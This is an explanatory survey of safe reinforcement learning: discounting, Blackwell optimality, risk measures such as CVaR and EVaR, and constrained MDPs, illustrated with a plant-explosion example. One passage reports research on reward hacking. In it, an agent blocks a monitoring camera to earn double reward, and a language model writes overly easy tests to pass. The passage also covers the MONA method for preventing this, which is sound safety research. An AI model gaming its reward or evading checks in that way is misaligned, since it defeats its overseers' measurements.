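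Average reward is also hard to learn from. An agent that takes the risky action on only 1% of its steps will still destroy the plant eventually, so its average reward is 0. Reducing that rate to 0.01% leaves the average at 0, and the average jumps to 1 only when the rate is exactly zero. Grand-Clément and Petrik note that such jumps can make gradient-based methods, which improve a policy by small changes, inefficient. At γ = 0.999, the agent with the 1% rate has a value of about 962, and its value rises steadily towards 1,000 as the rate falls. Discounted return is therefore easier to learn from, but it gives a policy that is certain to end in catastrophe almost the same value as the safe one.

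Nearly all recent algorithms for average reward also rely on strong assumptions about the MDP. A common one is that the MDP is weakly communicating, which means roughly that the agent can always return to any state it might want to revisit. An absorbing catastrophe that the agent can enter or avoid violates this assumption. Older linear programming methods do not need the assumption, but they require known transition probabilities.

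Blackwell optimality, which David Blackwell introduced in 1962, combines the two approaches. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is optimal for every γ from some threshold up to 1. It therefore has the highest possible average reward, but it would not waste its first million steps, because early rewards still matter. In the two-action example, the safe policy is Blackwell-optimal, with a threshold of 1/(1+p).

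Every finite MDP has such a policy. The Bellman equations for a fixed policy are linear, so its value in any state is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, and so is the difference between the values of two policies. In the two-action example, the numerator of that difference is γ(1+p) − 1. A polynomial is zero at only finitely many points unless it is zero everywhere, and a finite MDP has finitely many deterministic stationary policies. The ranking of these policies in each state therefore stops changing above some value of γ less than 1. A policy that is optimal at any γ above that value is optimal at every γ between that value and 1.

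Finding the last value of γ at which the optimal policy changes is harder than proving that it exists. Grand-Clément and Petrik give an example in which the agent can take a reward of 1 now, or wait for a reward of 6 at the next step and a loss of 8 at the step after. The second option is worth 6γ − 8γ², which is more than 1 only when γ is between 1/4 and 1/2. Raising γ from 0.2 to 0.4 therefore makes the agent accept a later loss that it used to avoid, and raising it to 0.6 makes the agent avoid the loss again. They prove that which of two policies is better can switch arbitrarily many times, at any chosen values of γ. A designer who raises γ until the agent behaves well may therefore still be below the last value at which the optimal policy changes.

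Grand-Clément and Petrik also give a formula for a γ that is guaranteed to be high enough, without assuming anything about how the states connect. In the two-action example with p = 1/200, the true threshold is only 0.995, but the formula gives a γ within about 1.6 × 10⁻⁴³ of 1, so close that standard computer arithmetic rounds it to 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik expect that others can tighten the bound.

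### What a longer horizon leaves open

A patient agent still accepts a catastrophe if the reward is high enough. At γ = 0.999, the risky policy becomes optimal again if the risky action's reward exceeds 5.995 per step. This threshold is 1 + γp/(1−γ), which grows without bound as γ approaches 1, so no fixed reward is high enough for a Blackwell-optimal policy to take this risk forever.

A Blackwell-optimal policy may take a one-time risk of catastrophe. Suppose the operator can stop production for one step to install an upgrade. With probability 0.995 the plant then produces 1.01 per step forever, instead of 1, and with probability 0.005 it explodes. At γ = 0.99 the upgrade is worth 0.99 × 0.995 × 1.01 × 100 ≈ 99.5, and leaving the plant alone is worth 100. At γ = 0.999 the upgrade is worth about 1,004, and leaving the plant alone is worth 1,000. The average reward with the upgrade is about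 1.005 per step, so the Blackwell-optimal policy installs it. In this example, a longer horizon makes the agent accept the risk of explosion.

Raising γ also doesn't make an agent avoid the catastrophe when the safe action earns no reward. Suppose keeping the plant shut gives a reward of 0, and running it gives 1 per step with the usual risk. Running it then has a higher value at every γ, and the Blackwell-optimal policy runs the plant until it explodes. A closed plant and an exploded one both give a reward of 0, so lengthening the horizon doesn't help the agent distinguish them.

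Yin and colleagues argue that raising γ may not close the gap between discounted and total reward. In their example, the agent starts in one of two states. In the first, it receives a reward of −1 whether it stays or moves to the second. In the second, it can receive −1 and leave for good, or receive γ and return to the first. Cycling forever from the second state has a discounted value of 0, which is better than the −1 for leaving. But each cycle loses 1−γ in undiscounted reward, so the total reward is minus infinity however close γ is to 1.

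The example works only because one of the rewards is γ itself, so the task changes whenever γ does. If that reward is fixed at 0.9, leaving is optimal once γ exceeds about 0.966; at 0.99, the threshold is about 0.997. With fixed rewards, a high enough γ solves the problem, which fits the existence of Blackwell-optimal policies. The example does show that no single value of γ is high enough for every task. Yin and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the reward lost through discounting, which becomes infinite when a run can cycle forever, but this does not prove that the loss is large.

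Learning also becomes harder as γ nears 1. Yin and colleagues cite earlier work in which high discount factors made training unstable and slow. The contraction argument explains part of the slowness, since value iteration needs about ten times as many rounds to guarantee a given accuracy at γ = 0.999 as at γ = 0.99.

### When a shorter horizon is better

An agent that has to estimate the transition probabilities from data can do better by planning less far ahead. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) distinguish the γ used to evaluate a policy from the γ the agent uses for planning. They generated 1,000 random MDPs with ten states and two actions, and gave the agent between 5 and 50 short runs of data to estimate each one from. They evaluated all policies at γ = 0.99. For every amount of data, the best planning γ was on average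 well below 0.99, and it rose as the data increased.

The explanation is overfitting. With the rewards held fixed, Jiang and colleagues count the policies that could be optimal for some set of transition probabilities. At γ = 0 there is only one, barring ties, because the agent always takes the highest immediate reward. At a high γ nearly every policy could be optimal, so errors in the model have more chances to make a bad policy look good. Their bound on the resulting loss has two terms. The first is the loss from neglecting later rewards, which vanishes as the planning γ approaches the true one. The second comes from errors in the model and shrinks as the data grow, but it contains a factor of 1/(1−γ)², which is 100 times as large at γ = 0.99 as at γ = 0.9.

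*Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) describes a related method that chooses a separate horizon for each state, based on how much error the model accumulates around that state.

These results concern the average reward lost in tasks with rewards between 0 and 1 and no catastrophe. They do not show that a short horizon makes a catastrophe less likely. If the catastrophe is rare, the data may not contain one. After trying the risky action 50 times, an agent has a 78% chance of never having seen it go wrong. In that case, a model based on the agent's counts would estimate p as 0, and the risky action would look better at any γ.

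A wrong reward function is a different reason to use a short horizon. An agent that plans many steps ahead can find elaborate ways to earn reward that its designer would not want, which researchers call reward hacking. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes training the agent on immediate reward only, which is the same as setting γ = 0. To keep the agent useful, an overseer adds a second reward for each action, based on how much the overseer expects it to help later. The agent then has no incentive to set up a hack that earns reward only in future steps, even one that nobody could detect.

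The Google DeepMind researchers tested this in three settings. In one, an agent on a small grid is meant to push a single box into a hole. A camera ends the run when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera and then push in two boxes for twice the reward. Hacking became more likely as the agent's optimisation horizon grew. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the released data that ordinary reinforcement learning ended with a hacking rate of 91.5%, compared with 0.0% for MONA. In another setting, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were too easy. MONA received less of the measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

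MONA makes the overseer responsible for all caution about the future. With γ = 0 and no overseer, the agent in the two-action example takes the risky action, because 2 is more than 1. An overseer who expects the plant to earn another 1,000 would estimate that a risky step reduces expected production by 0.005 × 1,000 = 5. If she deducts 5 from the reward for the risky action, the agent takes the safe action, but she deducts nothing if she does not know that the plant can explode.

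The overseer's judgement also has to come from prediction. In the third setting, a model had to assess loan applications without using nationality. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the results of simulated decisions, multi-step hacking returned. They acknowledge that MONA does not prevent single-step hacks and may rule out good strategies that no overseer would recognise. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025. Heath replaced the perfect overseer in the grid task with one learned from data. The best version produced no hacking, but the agent did what was intended in only 11.9% of runs, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer. The agent may have had too little training, since those trials used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment.

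In principle, one can always move foresight from the discount factor into the reward in this way. Pitis starts from seven axioms for rational preferences over policies, and proves that for any fixed γ some reward function makes the right policy optimal:

R(s,a) = U∗(s,a) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) U∗(s′)

Here U∗ is the utility of acting as well as possible from then on. At γ = 0, the reward is the action's full long-run utility, which a perfect overseer would supply. A low γ therefore does not force the agent into a distant catastrophe if someone else has already worked out the long-run consequences.

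The guarantee covers only the optimal policy. Pitis imagines an agent that walks for ever along a cliff with three parallel paths, and can jump down to a lower path but never climb back. Walking for ever on the low path has a utility of 100, on the middle path 0 and on the high path 50. Pitis also assigns utilities to routes that jump down along the way. At γ = 0.9, the rewards that give the best routes their correct values give the high path a value of −30 and the middle path −20, which reverses their order. The same reversal occurs at every fixed γ. Real agents often end up with a suboptimal policy, so rewards that correctly identify the best policy could still lead them to the worse of two suboptimal ones.

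The axioms permit a discount that varies with the state and action, and it may exceed 1 for a while as long as the agent discounts in the long run. Researchers are still developing variable discounts, such as the state-dependent one in *AdaGamma* (2026). A designer could use a variable discount to give full weight to losses that follow a dangerous action while discounting routine work, but she would have to know which actions are dangerous.

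## Replacing the average with a measure of risk

Adding a penalty or raising γ changes the returns, but the agent still ranks policies by their average return, which doesn't show how widely the returns vary. Petrik's lecture slides *Safe RL* (2023) give the example of a farm where an agent decides how much pesticide to use. Three policies all have an expected profit of $1,000 a season, but one earns close to that in most seasons, while the profits of the other two vary much more. One run of the task lasts a year, and a farmer who goes bankrupt in a bad first year has no later years in which to make up the loss.

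Su (2025), in *Efficient Algorithms for Mitigating Uncertainty and Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, objects that maximising the average means accepting arbitrarily large risks to raise it. The average is also a poor guide when the law of large numbers does not apply, as with an absorbing catastrophe, which happens at most once in a run. Critics of expected return therefore want to replace the average with a risk measure, a rule that turns the whole distribution of returns into a different number, and have the agent choose the policy with the highest number.

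### Ways to summarise a return

The simplest risk measure is the worst-case return, min G, where G is the policy's return. In 1994 Matthias Heger adapted Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates action-values from experience, to maximise this worst case. The measure doesn't depend on how likely each possible return is, so if every policy has some chance of causing an explosion, a policy with a one-in-a-billion chance can score as badly as one with a one-in-two chance.

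A variance penalty keeps the average but subtracts a multiple of the spread:

E[G] − λ Var(G)

Petrik objects that subtracting λ times the variance penalises unusually good returns as well as bad ones. With λ = 0.1, a free lottery ticket that pays 0 or 100 with equal probability scores 50 − 250 = −200, so the agent would turn it down.

Ronald Howard and James Matheson studied exponential utility in MDPs in 1972. It leads to the entropic risk measure:

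ERMβ(G) = −(1/β) log E[exp(−βG)]

The exponential gives low returns much more influence than high ones. As β approaches 0, the measure approaches the average, and as β grows, it approaches the worst case. The measure ranks policies by expected utility, where a return G has utility −exp(−βG), so it is compatible with von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

Value at risk (VaR) ignores the worst fraction α of outcomes and reports the lowest return among the rest:

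VaRα(G) = sup { z : Pr(G < z) ≤ α }

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over that worst fraction:

CVaRα(G) = sup over z of ( z − (1/α) E[max(z − G, 0)] )

The best z is the VaR. The formula takes this value and subtracts the average shortfall below it, multiplied by 1/α because the shortfalls all occur within a fraction α of outcomes. Banking regulators use CVaR as a standard measure of market risk.

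Entropic value at risk (EVaR) is built from the entropic risk measure, but its parameter α has the same meaning as in VaR and CVaR:

EVaRα(G) = sup over β > 0 of ( ERMβ(G) + (log α)/β )

For any α, VaR is at least as high as CVaR, and CVaR is at least as high as EVaR.

### A loss of 500

Suppose option A pays 10 with probability 0.99 and −500 with probability 0.01, while option B always pays 4. A has the higher average, 4.9. But the worst 5% of A's outcomes consist of the 1% chance of −500 and a further 4% in which A pays 10, so its CVaR is

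(0.01 × (−500) + 0.04 × 10) / 0.05 = −92

and CVaR prefers B. The table also shows what happens when the chance of losing 500 falls to one in a million. VaR, CVaR and EVaR all use α = 0.05.

| Measure | A, 1% chance of −500 | A, one-in-a-million chance | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 4.9 | 9.9995 | 4 |
| Worst case | −500 | −500 | 4 |
| Average − 0.01 × variance | −20.8 | 9.997 | 4 |
| Entropic risk, β = 0.01 | −86.7 | 9.98 | 4 |
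| VaR | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| CVaR | −92 | 9.99 | 4 |
| EVaR | −382 | −122 | 4 |

A has the higher VaR in both cases, because a loss with a 1% chance falls within the 5% of outcomes that VaR leaves out. A's VaR would still be 10 if the loss were 500 million. Petrik also warns against the common shortcut of computing CVaR by averaging all returns at or below the VaR, which is wrong when returns take only a few distinct values. Here the shortcut would average all of A's outcomes and give 4.9.

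When the loss becomes very rare, A is again the better choice under CVaR. CVaR equals the lowest average that can be obtained by changing the probabilities of the outcomes, if none may be multiplied by more than 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05. A 1% chance can therefore be raised to 20%, which gives 0.2 × (−500) + 0.8 × 10 = −92, but a one-in-a-million chance can be raised only to 20 in a million. At that probability, A would be the worse choice under CVaR only if the loss exceeded about 300,000, and under the plain average only if it exceeded about 6 million.

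EVaR has no such cap. Its adversary may change the probabilities in any way that keeps the total distortion, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, within log(1/α). The adversary can raise the chance of −500 from one in a million to about 26%, so EVaR still ranks B higher, and would do so until the true chance of the loss fell to about 10⁻¹¹³. A designer who thinks CVaR gives too little weight to rare disasters may therefore find EVaR far too strict, since using it can mean giving up a nearly certain gain of 6 to avoid a loss that will almost certainly never happen.

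Defenders of expected return can reply that if −500 already measures the full harm, giving the loss extra weight counts part of it twice. If the choice came up 10,000 times and the payoffs added up, A's total would be higher than B's with about 96% probability. An agent facing a catastrophe can't rely on repetition, but the axioms behind expected utility also apply to single choices, and CVaR violates the independence axiom.

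In the two-action example, CVaR changes the ranking. At γ = 0.99 and p = 0.005, the worst 5% of risky runs end in catastrophe within 11 steps and have an average return of 10.8, compared with 100 for the safe policy. But the cap of 1/α limits this effect. If p is only 0.0001, the risky policy is still certain to end in catastrophe, but its CVaR is about 161, so it ranks above the safe policy.

### What dynamic programming needs

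The Bellman equation relies on properties of the average. In *Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, Hau, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2023) identify two that most risk measures do not have together. The first is the tower property, which means that averaging the conditional averages gives the overall average. An agent can therefore work out the value of each next state separately and then combine these values. The second is that multiplying every return by γ multiplies the average by γ. VaR, CVaR and EVaR all lack the tower property.

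If the state doesn't record earlier losses, the best action can depend on the history. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of losing 600 and then, in the same state whether or not it lost, chooses between A and B. A gives −500 with probability 1% and 10 otherwise, while B always gives 4. The agent maximises CVaR at the 5% level, which is its average total over the worst 5% of runs. Always choosing B gives a CVaR of −236, and always choosing A gives −332. The best policy is to choose A after the loss and B otherwise, which gives about −235.6. A run that has lost 600 is in the worst 5% whichever action the agent takes. CVaR is an ordinary average within that 5%, so A is better there because its average payoff is higher.

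No stationary policy can do this, and the policy that does is inconsistent over time. If the agent recalculated CVaR after the loss, counting only future rewards, it would choose B. Adding the reward collected so far to the state restores the Markov property. This method is correct, but the total can take a continuum of values even when the original MDP is finite, so it requires a lot of computation. Petrik notes that finding a policy with the best VaR is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can solve every case unless P = NP.

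The entropic risk measure has the tower property. Apart from its limiting cases, the average and the worst case, it is the only measure with this property that depends only on the distribution of returns. But its rankings can change with the units. With β = 0.0001, it ranks A above B if the payoffs are in dollars, and B above A if the same payoffs are in cents. Discounting also changes the scale of later rewards, so Hau, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh multiply β by γ at each step. This gives a valid dynamic program, and its optimal policy depends on the time but not on the rest of the history.

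The agent therefore becomes less cautious over time. In the two-action example with β = 1, it begins with the safe action. After 700 steps its β has fallen to about 0.0009, and the risky policy is worth about 132 while the safe policy is worth 100. From then on the optimal policy takes the risky action at every step, so the catastrophe is certain. The same happens for any finite initial β, though the timing depends on its value.

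A different repair applies CVaR separately at each step, to the value of the next state:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ CVaRα(V(s′)) ]

With α = 0.05, this nested CVaR treats the two-action example as if p were 0.1 instead of 0.005. The risky policy is then worth only 18.3, far less than the safe policy. The disadvantage is that the score no longer depends only on the distribution of returns. Two policies with identical distributions can have different scores, and the agent may even prefer the policy with more variable returns. Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, regard the two approaches as separate modelling choices. Measuring the risk of the whole return may let the agent visit high-risk states as long as the run as a whole is acceptable, while measuring risk at every step makes the agent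 more cautious, perhaps too cautious.

### A popular method that fails

In 2015 Yinlam Chow and colleagues proposed another way to optimise the CVaR of the whole return, by adding the current risk level, a number between 0 and 1, to the state. A computer can store values for only finitely many risk levels, so it has to use a grid of them. Many researchers adopted the method, believing that a fine enough grid would give the optimal policy.

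Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, proved that this is false with an example that lasts a single step. The agent starts in one of two states with equal probability. In the first state it can take 0 for certain, or gamble on a 60% chance of 100 and a 40% chance of −50. In the second it always receives 10. With α = 0.5, taking the certain 0 gives a CVaR of 0. If the agent gambles, it has a 20% chance overall of −50, so its CVaR is

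(0.2 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10) / 0.5 = −14

The best possible CVaR is therefore 0, but the method calculates a value of 4.

The method gets the order of the choices wrong. In the definition of CVaR, the agent fixes its policy first, and the adversary then picks the worst weights for that policy. The method instead has the adversary pick weights for the two states before the agent chooses the best action for those weights. This gives the agent an advantage, so the calculated value can be too high. Here the adversary gives the first state a weight of 0.6. At the corresponding risk level, gambling and taking the certain 0 are equally good, so the method may pick the gamble and end up with −14. A finer grid does not help, because it does not change the order.

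Hau and colleagues list several published algorithms that rely on this mistake, and an application to planning the movements of automated vehicles. The CVaR method evaluates a fixed policy correctly but fails when used to find the best one. A similar method for EVaR can overestimate the value of even a fixed policy. Hau and colleagues correct that calculation, but the corrected version still cannot find the best policy. For VaR, a corrected version of the method works, because VaR involves two maximisations whose order does not matter. VaR is therefore the only one of the three measures for which this approach finds an optimal policy, but it ignores the size of the worst losses.

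### Risk without discounting

The entropic measures are easier to optimise when the criterion is total reward, the undiscounted sum of rewards. *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2024) proves that a deterministic stationary policy is then optimal for both entropic risk and EVaR, and that versions of value iteration, policy iteration and linear programming can find one. VaR and CVaR still require policies that depend on the history.

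The theorem requires the MDP to be transient, which means that the expected number of steps before the process ends is finite under every stationary policy. The two-action example fails this condition because the safe policy runs forever. For entropic risk, the optimal value must also be finite. Suppose a process gives a reward of −0.2 per step and ends with probability 0.1 after each one. Its average total is −2. At β = 0.5 its entropic value is about −6.1, and above β ≈ 0.53 it is minus infinity, because the exponential weight on long runs grows faster than their probability shrinks.

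The same process shows that a discount factor is no longer interchangeable with a chance of ending. If the cost of 0.2 per step continued forever with γ = 0.9, the return would always be −2, so no risk measure would change it. Su and colleagues conclude that modelling a chance of ending as a discount is wrong when the agent is risk-averse.

In the two-action example, replacing the discount factor of 0.99 with a 1% chance that the plant's licence expires after each step reverses the policies' ranking by CVaR. The averages remain 100 for the safe policy and 133.8 for the risky one. With discounting, CVaR over the worst 5% was 100 for the safe policy and 10.8 for the risky one. With the expiring licence, it is 3.0 for the safe policy and 4.4 for the risky one. The safe policy's return is no longer guaranteed, because the plant may close after only a few steps.

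Su and colleagues tested EVaR on a gambler who wins each bet with probability 0.68 and may stop at any time. The gambler keeps the final capital, up to 7, and receives −1 for going broke. At α = 0.2 the best policy was never to bet. At α = 0.4 the gambler bet 1 unit at a time and stopped with 1 unit left. In 7,000 simulated games at that level, the final capital was always 1 or 7. At α = 0.7 and 0.9 the gambler sometimes went broke. Risk aversion therefore had the intended effect in this task, where the rewards include a penalty for going broke.

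### Learning from samples

So far the agent has known the transition probabilities. An agent that has to learn them needs more data the more cautious it is, because it has to estimate rarer events. Mortensen and Talebi study agents that can draw samples from a simulator and apply a risk measure at every step. For CVaR, they prove that the number of samples needed to find a nearly optimal policy grows at least as fast as 1/α². Looking at the worst 5% instead of the worst 50% multiplies this lower bound by 100. For entropic risk, their upper bound grows exponentially with the effective horizon.

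When the risk measure is the worst case, no number of samples guarantees a good result in every MDP. Two plants may be identical except that one can never explode and the other explodes with some tiny probability. Their worst cases are very different, but for any given number of samples, if that probability is small enough, the samples will probably look the same for both plants. Mortensen and Talebi note that the same is true when the measure applies to the whole return.

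For risk measures applied to the whole return, *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) gives an upper bound that grows with the square of a constant that depends on the measure. For the plain average, the constant is 1 and the bound matches the best possible rate. Su proves that a form of Q-learning, which does not first estimate the transition probabilities, converges to the optimal values for entropic risk and EVaR under total reward.

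An agent can also guard against errors in its estimates. Robust methods, as Petrik describes them, choose the policy that does best under the worst transition probabilities within some distance of the estimate. Suppose the agent in the discounted two-action example estimates p at 0.005 but allows for values up to 0.015. It takes the safe action, because at γ = 0.99 the risky policy is optimal only for p below about 0.0101. Robust methods protect against a known hazard whose probability is uncertain, but not against a hazard missing from the model.

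### Aiming for a target

The agent can maximise the probability that its return reaches a target ρ, rather than the average of its worst returns. *R2L* (Farhi, 2025, preprint) does this by including in the state the return still needed to reach the target. Each reward reduces the amount needed, and the agent succeeds when nothing more is needed. Success counts as 1 and failure as 0, so the probability of success is an ordinary expected value and standard algorithms can maximise it. Farhi applies the method to a driver who wants to arrive within a time limit and may choose a route that is slower on average if it gives a better chance of arriving on time.

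The result depends heavily on the target. With ρ = 4, option B is certain to succeed. With ρ = 5, B can't succeed and A succeeds with probability 99%, so the agent chooses A. It would make the same choice if the possible loss were 5 million instead of 500, because every return below the target counts equally as a failure.

In the discounted two-action example, the safe policy is certain to reach a target of 100 but never reaches 101, while the risky policy reaches either target in 71% of runs. Raising the target from 100 to 101 therefore leads the agent to choose a policy that is certain to end in catastrophe.

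### Catastrophes missing from the reward

All these measures depend on the returns, and a return includes only what the designer has rewarded or penalised. In the version of the two-action example with an expiring licence, the return does not distinguish a run that ends in an explosion from one that ends with an ordinary closure.

No risk measure helps in this case, because the risky policy is at least as likely as the safe one to exceed any given return. The chance of a total above 2k is 0.98505ᵏ for the risky policy, which earns 2 per step, and 0.9801ᵏ for the safe policy, which must survive twice as many steps. The risky policy's worst return is also higher, at 2 instead of 1. It therefore ranks at least as high as the safe policy under VaR, CVaR and EVaR for every α, ranks higher under entropic risk for every β, and is at least as likely to reach any target return.

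A penalty for the explosion changes this. The safe policy has the higher average return only if the penalty is above about 101, but a penalty of 10 is enough to rank it higher by CVaR over the worst 5%.

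## Treating catastrophe as a constraint

A designer who adds a penalty for an explosion has to choose the size of the penalty, but she can't tell from the size alone how often the plant will explode. To find out, she has to compute the best policy for that penalty and then work out that policy's catastrophe probability. Many safety requirements are already stated as probabilities, such as at most one explosion in ten thousand plant lifetimes. Supporters of constraints therefore leave the catastrophe out of the return and have the agent maximise return only among policies whose catastrophe probability is low enough.

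Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, also give a moral reason for treating catastrophe as a constraint. If a chemical plant's return measures its yield, they think it is inappropriate to include a penalty for an explosion that may kill people in the same number.

### Two kinds of limit

The standard model is the constrained MDP, the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. It gives each state and action a cost c as well as a reward r, and sets a limit d on the expected discounted cost:

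maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ,aₜ)] ≤ d

Both averages are for a given starting state, or a given distribution over starting states. A chance-constrained MDP instead limits the catastrophe probability:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ)] subject to Pr(the agent ever enters a catastrophic state) ≤ Δ

Limiting the probability of catastrophe gives a constrained MDP with undiscounted costs. Geibel and Wysotzki show this by assigning a one-time cost of 1 to a catastrophe and no cost to anything else. The total cost of a run is then 1 if it meets the catastrophe and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected total cost is the probability of catastrophe. That probability is therefore a value function with a discount factor of 1, and an agent can learn it from experience like any other value function.

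In the two-action example, let the limit Δ on the probability of catastrophe be 10%. A policy that keeps taking the risky action at any fixed rate can't meet this limit, so the best policy takes the risky action for the first 21 steps, which gives a catastrophe probability of 9.99%, and the safe action from then on. (To reach exactly 10%, it would also take the risky action on step 22 with a probability of about 2%.) At γ = 0.99, its expected discounted return is 109.2, compared with 100 for the safe policy and 133.8 for the risky one. The risky steps come first because early rewards count for more, while a catastrophe counts the same towards the limit whenever it happens.

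### Linear programming

When the transition probabilities are known, a linear program can solve the discounted problem exactly. A linear program maximises a weighted sum of unknowns subject to linear equations and inequalities. Here the unknowns are state-action frequencies: x(s,a) is the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with later times discounted. The return is Σ r(s,a)x(s,a) and the cost is Σ c(s,a)x(s,a). The frequencies also have to balance, because the agent can only be in a state if it started there or arrived from somewhere:

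Σₐ x(s′,a) = μ(s′) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) x(s,a)

Here μ(s′) is the probability of starting in s′, and the sum on the right runs over all states s and actions a. Any non-negative frequencies that satisfy these equations result from some policy. In state s, that policy takes action a with probability x(s,a) divided by the sum of x(s,a′) over all actions a′.

For the two-action example, let x₁ and x₂ be the frequencies of the safe and the risky action in the ordinary state. The balance equation is

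x₁ + x₂ = 1 + 0.99x₁ + 0.98505x₂

and the program maximises x₁ + 2x₂. A risky step has an expected cost of 0.005, so a limit of 0.1 on the discounted cost allows x₂ to be at most 20. The balance equation then gives x₁ = 70.1, for a return of 110.1. The corresponding policy takes the risky action with probability 20/90.1, or about 22%, at every step.

### How a discounted limit permits late failures

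The 22% policy keeps its discounted cost within the limit of 0.1, but it is still certain to end in catastrophe because it never stops taking risks. The catastrophe happens after about 900 steps on average, and one at step 900 adds only about 0.0001 to the discounted cost.

Another policy has the same return and the same discounted cost, but its catastrophe probability is about 11%. It takes the risky action for 23 steps, takes it with probability 59% on the 24th, and avoids it after that. Any limit on discounted cost that allows this policy also allows the one that is certain to destroy the plant. In this example, even the smallest positive limit allows a policy that is certain to end in catastrophe. A limit of 0.34 excludes no policy, because always taking the risky action has a discounted cost of 0.334.

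Geibel and Wysotzki warn that discounting underestimates the actual risk. Expected discounted cost is still a common choice in safe reinforcement learning, and *SGPC* (2026) uses it to define the problem.

Discounting can also overstate a risk. In *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability*, Otsubo (2024) studies tasks where failure means never reaching a goal, and gives the agent a penalty of 1−γ for every step before it reaches the goal. At γ = 0.99, an agent that is certain to reach the goal after ten steps has a total discounted penalty of about 0.096, although its failure probability is 0. Any policy that keeps the discounted penalty within a limit also keeps the failure probability within it, and the two values converge as γ approaches 1. Discounting overstates the risk here because the penalty is for not having reached the goal yet, rather than for a failure that has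 already happened.

### Lagrange multipliers

A linear program needs a variable for every state and action, so it becomes unmanageable in large problems. The usual alternative moves the constraint into the objective:

L(π,λ) = Vr(π) − λ(Vc(π) − d)

Vr and Vc are the policy's expected discounted reward and cost, and λ is a number called the Lagrange multiplier. For a fixed λ, the task is an ordinary MDP with reward r − λc. The algorithm alternates between improving the policy and adjusting λ. It raises λ when the cost is above the limit and lowers it, though never below 0, when the cost is below the limit. The algorithm, rather than the designer, therefore sets the penalty λ.

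In the two-action example, λ would fluctuate around 101, where the safe and risky actions tie, so the algorithm can alternate between always and never taking the risk without settling on the 22% policy. There is a separate dispute about whether a fixed penalty could achieve the same result as the constraint.

### Learning the risk separately

Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm learns two numbers for each action in each state: the usual action-value and the probability of ending in an error state, which is their name for a catastrophic state. It then chooses the action with the highest

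ξ × value − risk

The designer chooses a limit on risk, and the algorithm searches for the weight ξ. It starts with ξ at 0, so the agent first learns to minimise risk and the designer can see whether the limit is attainable. The algorithm then raises ξ in small steps, learning again after each one, until the risk in some state exceeds the limit.

The algorithm was first tested on a six-by-six grid. Eleven cells along two edges are error states, one goal is beside them, and another is in the opposite corner. Each move goes in an unintended direction with probability 0.21. Reaching a goal earns 1, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and an error ends the run but carries no other penalty. Without a limit on risk, the best policy had an average value of 0.46, but its risk exceeded the permitted 13% in two cells. The policy with the lowest risk had an average value of 0.442. At ξ = 0.64, the algorithm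 found a policy between these two that kept the risk within 13% in every cell outside the error states.

The second test used a tank that feeds a distillation column. The controller should keep the outflow near 0.8 over 16 steps, while random inflows push the tank's level up and down. An error occurs if the level leaves its permitted range. The table gives the squared deviation from the ideal outflow, so lower numbers are better.

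| Controller | Level in range with probability 80% | With probability 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier analytical method, outflows fixed in advance | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Learned, reacts to the tank's level | 0.0076 | 0.0200 |
| Learned, outflows fixed in advance | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |

The learned controller did best when it could use the level, which the analytical method of Li and others could not. When its outflows were fixed in advance, as the analytical method's were, the learned controller did better than that method at 80% and worse at 90%. Its advantage in the comparison therefore came partly from having more information.

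Geibel and Wysotzki also tried a method that adjusts for variable returns. It chose an outflow of 0.8 at every step, whatever level of caution they set. The reward doesn't depend on whether the level stays in range, so this policy gets the best possible return in every run, with no variation, but a constraint on the error probability excludes it.

The algorithm is a heuristic. It considers only deterministic stationary policies, partly because their behaviour is easier to predict. In the two-action example, it could therefore only return the safe policy, worth 100, and would miss the one worth 109.2. It can also oscillate without settling when rewards are discounted and the risk is not, although this caused little trouble in the grid.

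### Spending a risk allowance

In a harder version of the tank task, which also limited chemical concentrations, the lowest risk the algorithm could reach was 6.2%. A designer who required a risk of at most 5% would have needed a rule for what to do next. *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2020) includes such a rule in the problem definition. The agent maximises expected discounted return among policies whose catastrophe probability is at most Δ. If no policy meets that limit, the agent minimises the catastrophe probability and uses expected return only to break ties.

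Under this rule, the agent continues at the lowest risk available, even when the designer might prefer not to run the plant at all. The rule also has no effect in Chen's failing firm, where every policy has a 100% risk and the agent would gamble as before.

The RAlph algorithm borrows its search method from AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Before each action, RAlph simulates possible futures and arranges them as a tree. A learned predictor estimates the return and the risk beyond the end of each branch. RAlph then solves a linear program over the tree to set the probability of each action, maximising the estimated return while keeping the estimated risk within the allowance. The linear program stays small because it covers only the sampled futures.

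After each step, RAlph has to update the allowance. Suppose it is 0.6, and the agent takes an action that leads to failure half the time. The failing branch uses up 0.5 of the allowance and leaves 0.1 for the surviving branch. That branch has a probability of 0.5, so an agent that survives may run a further risk of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Without this update, an agent in the two-action example would plan afresh at every step with a new 10% allowance, so it would always be at the start of its 21 risky steps and never reach the safe ones.

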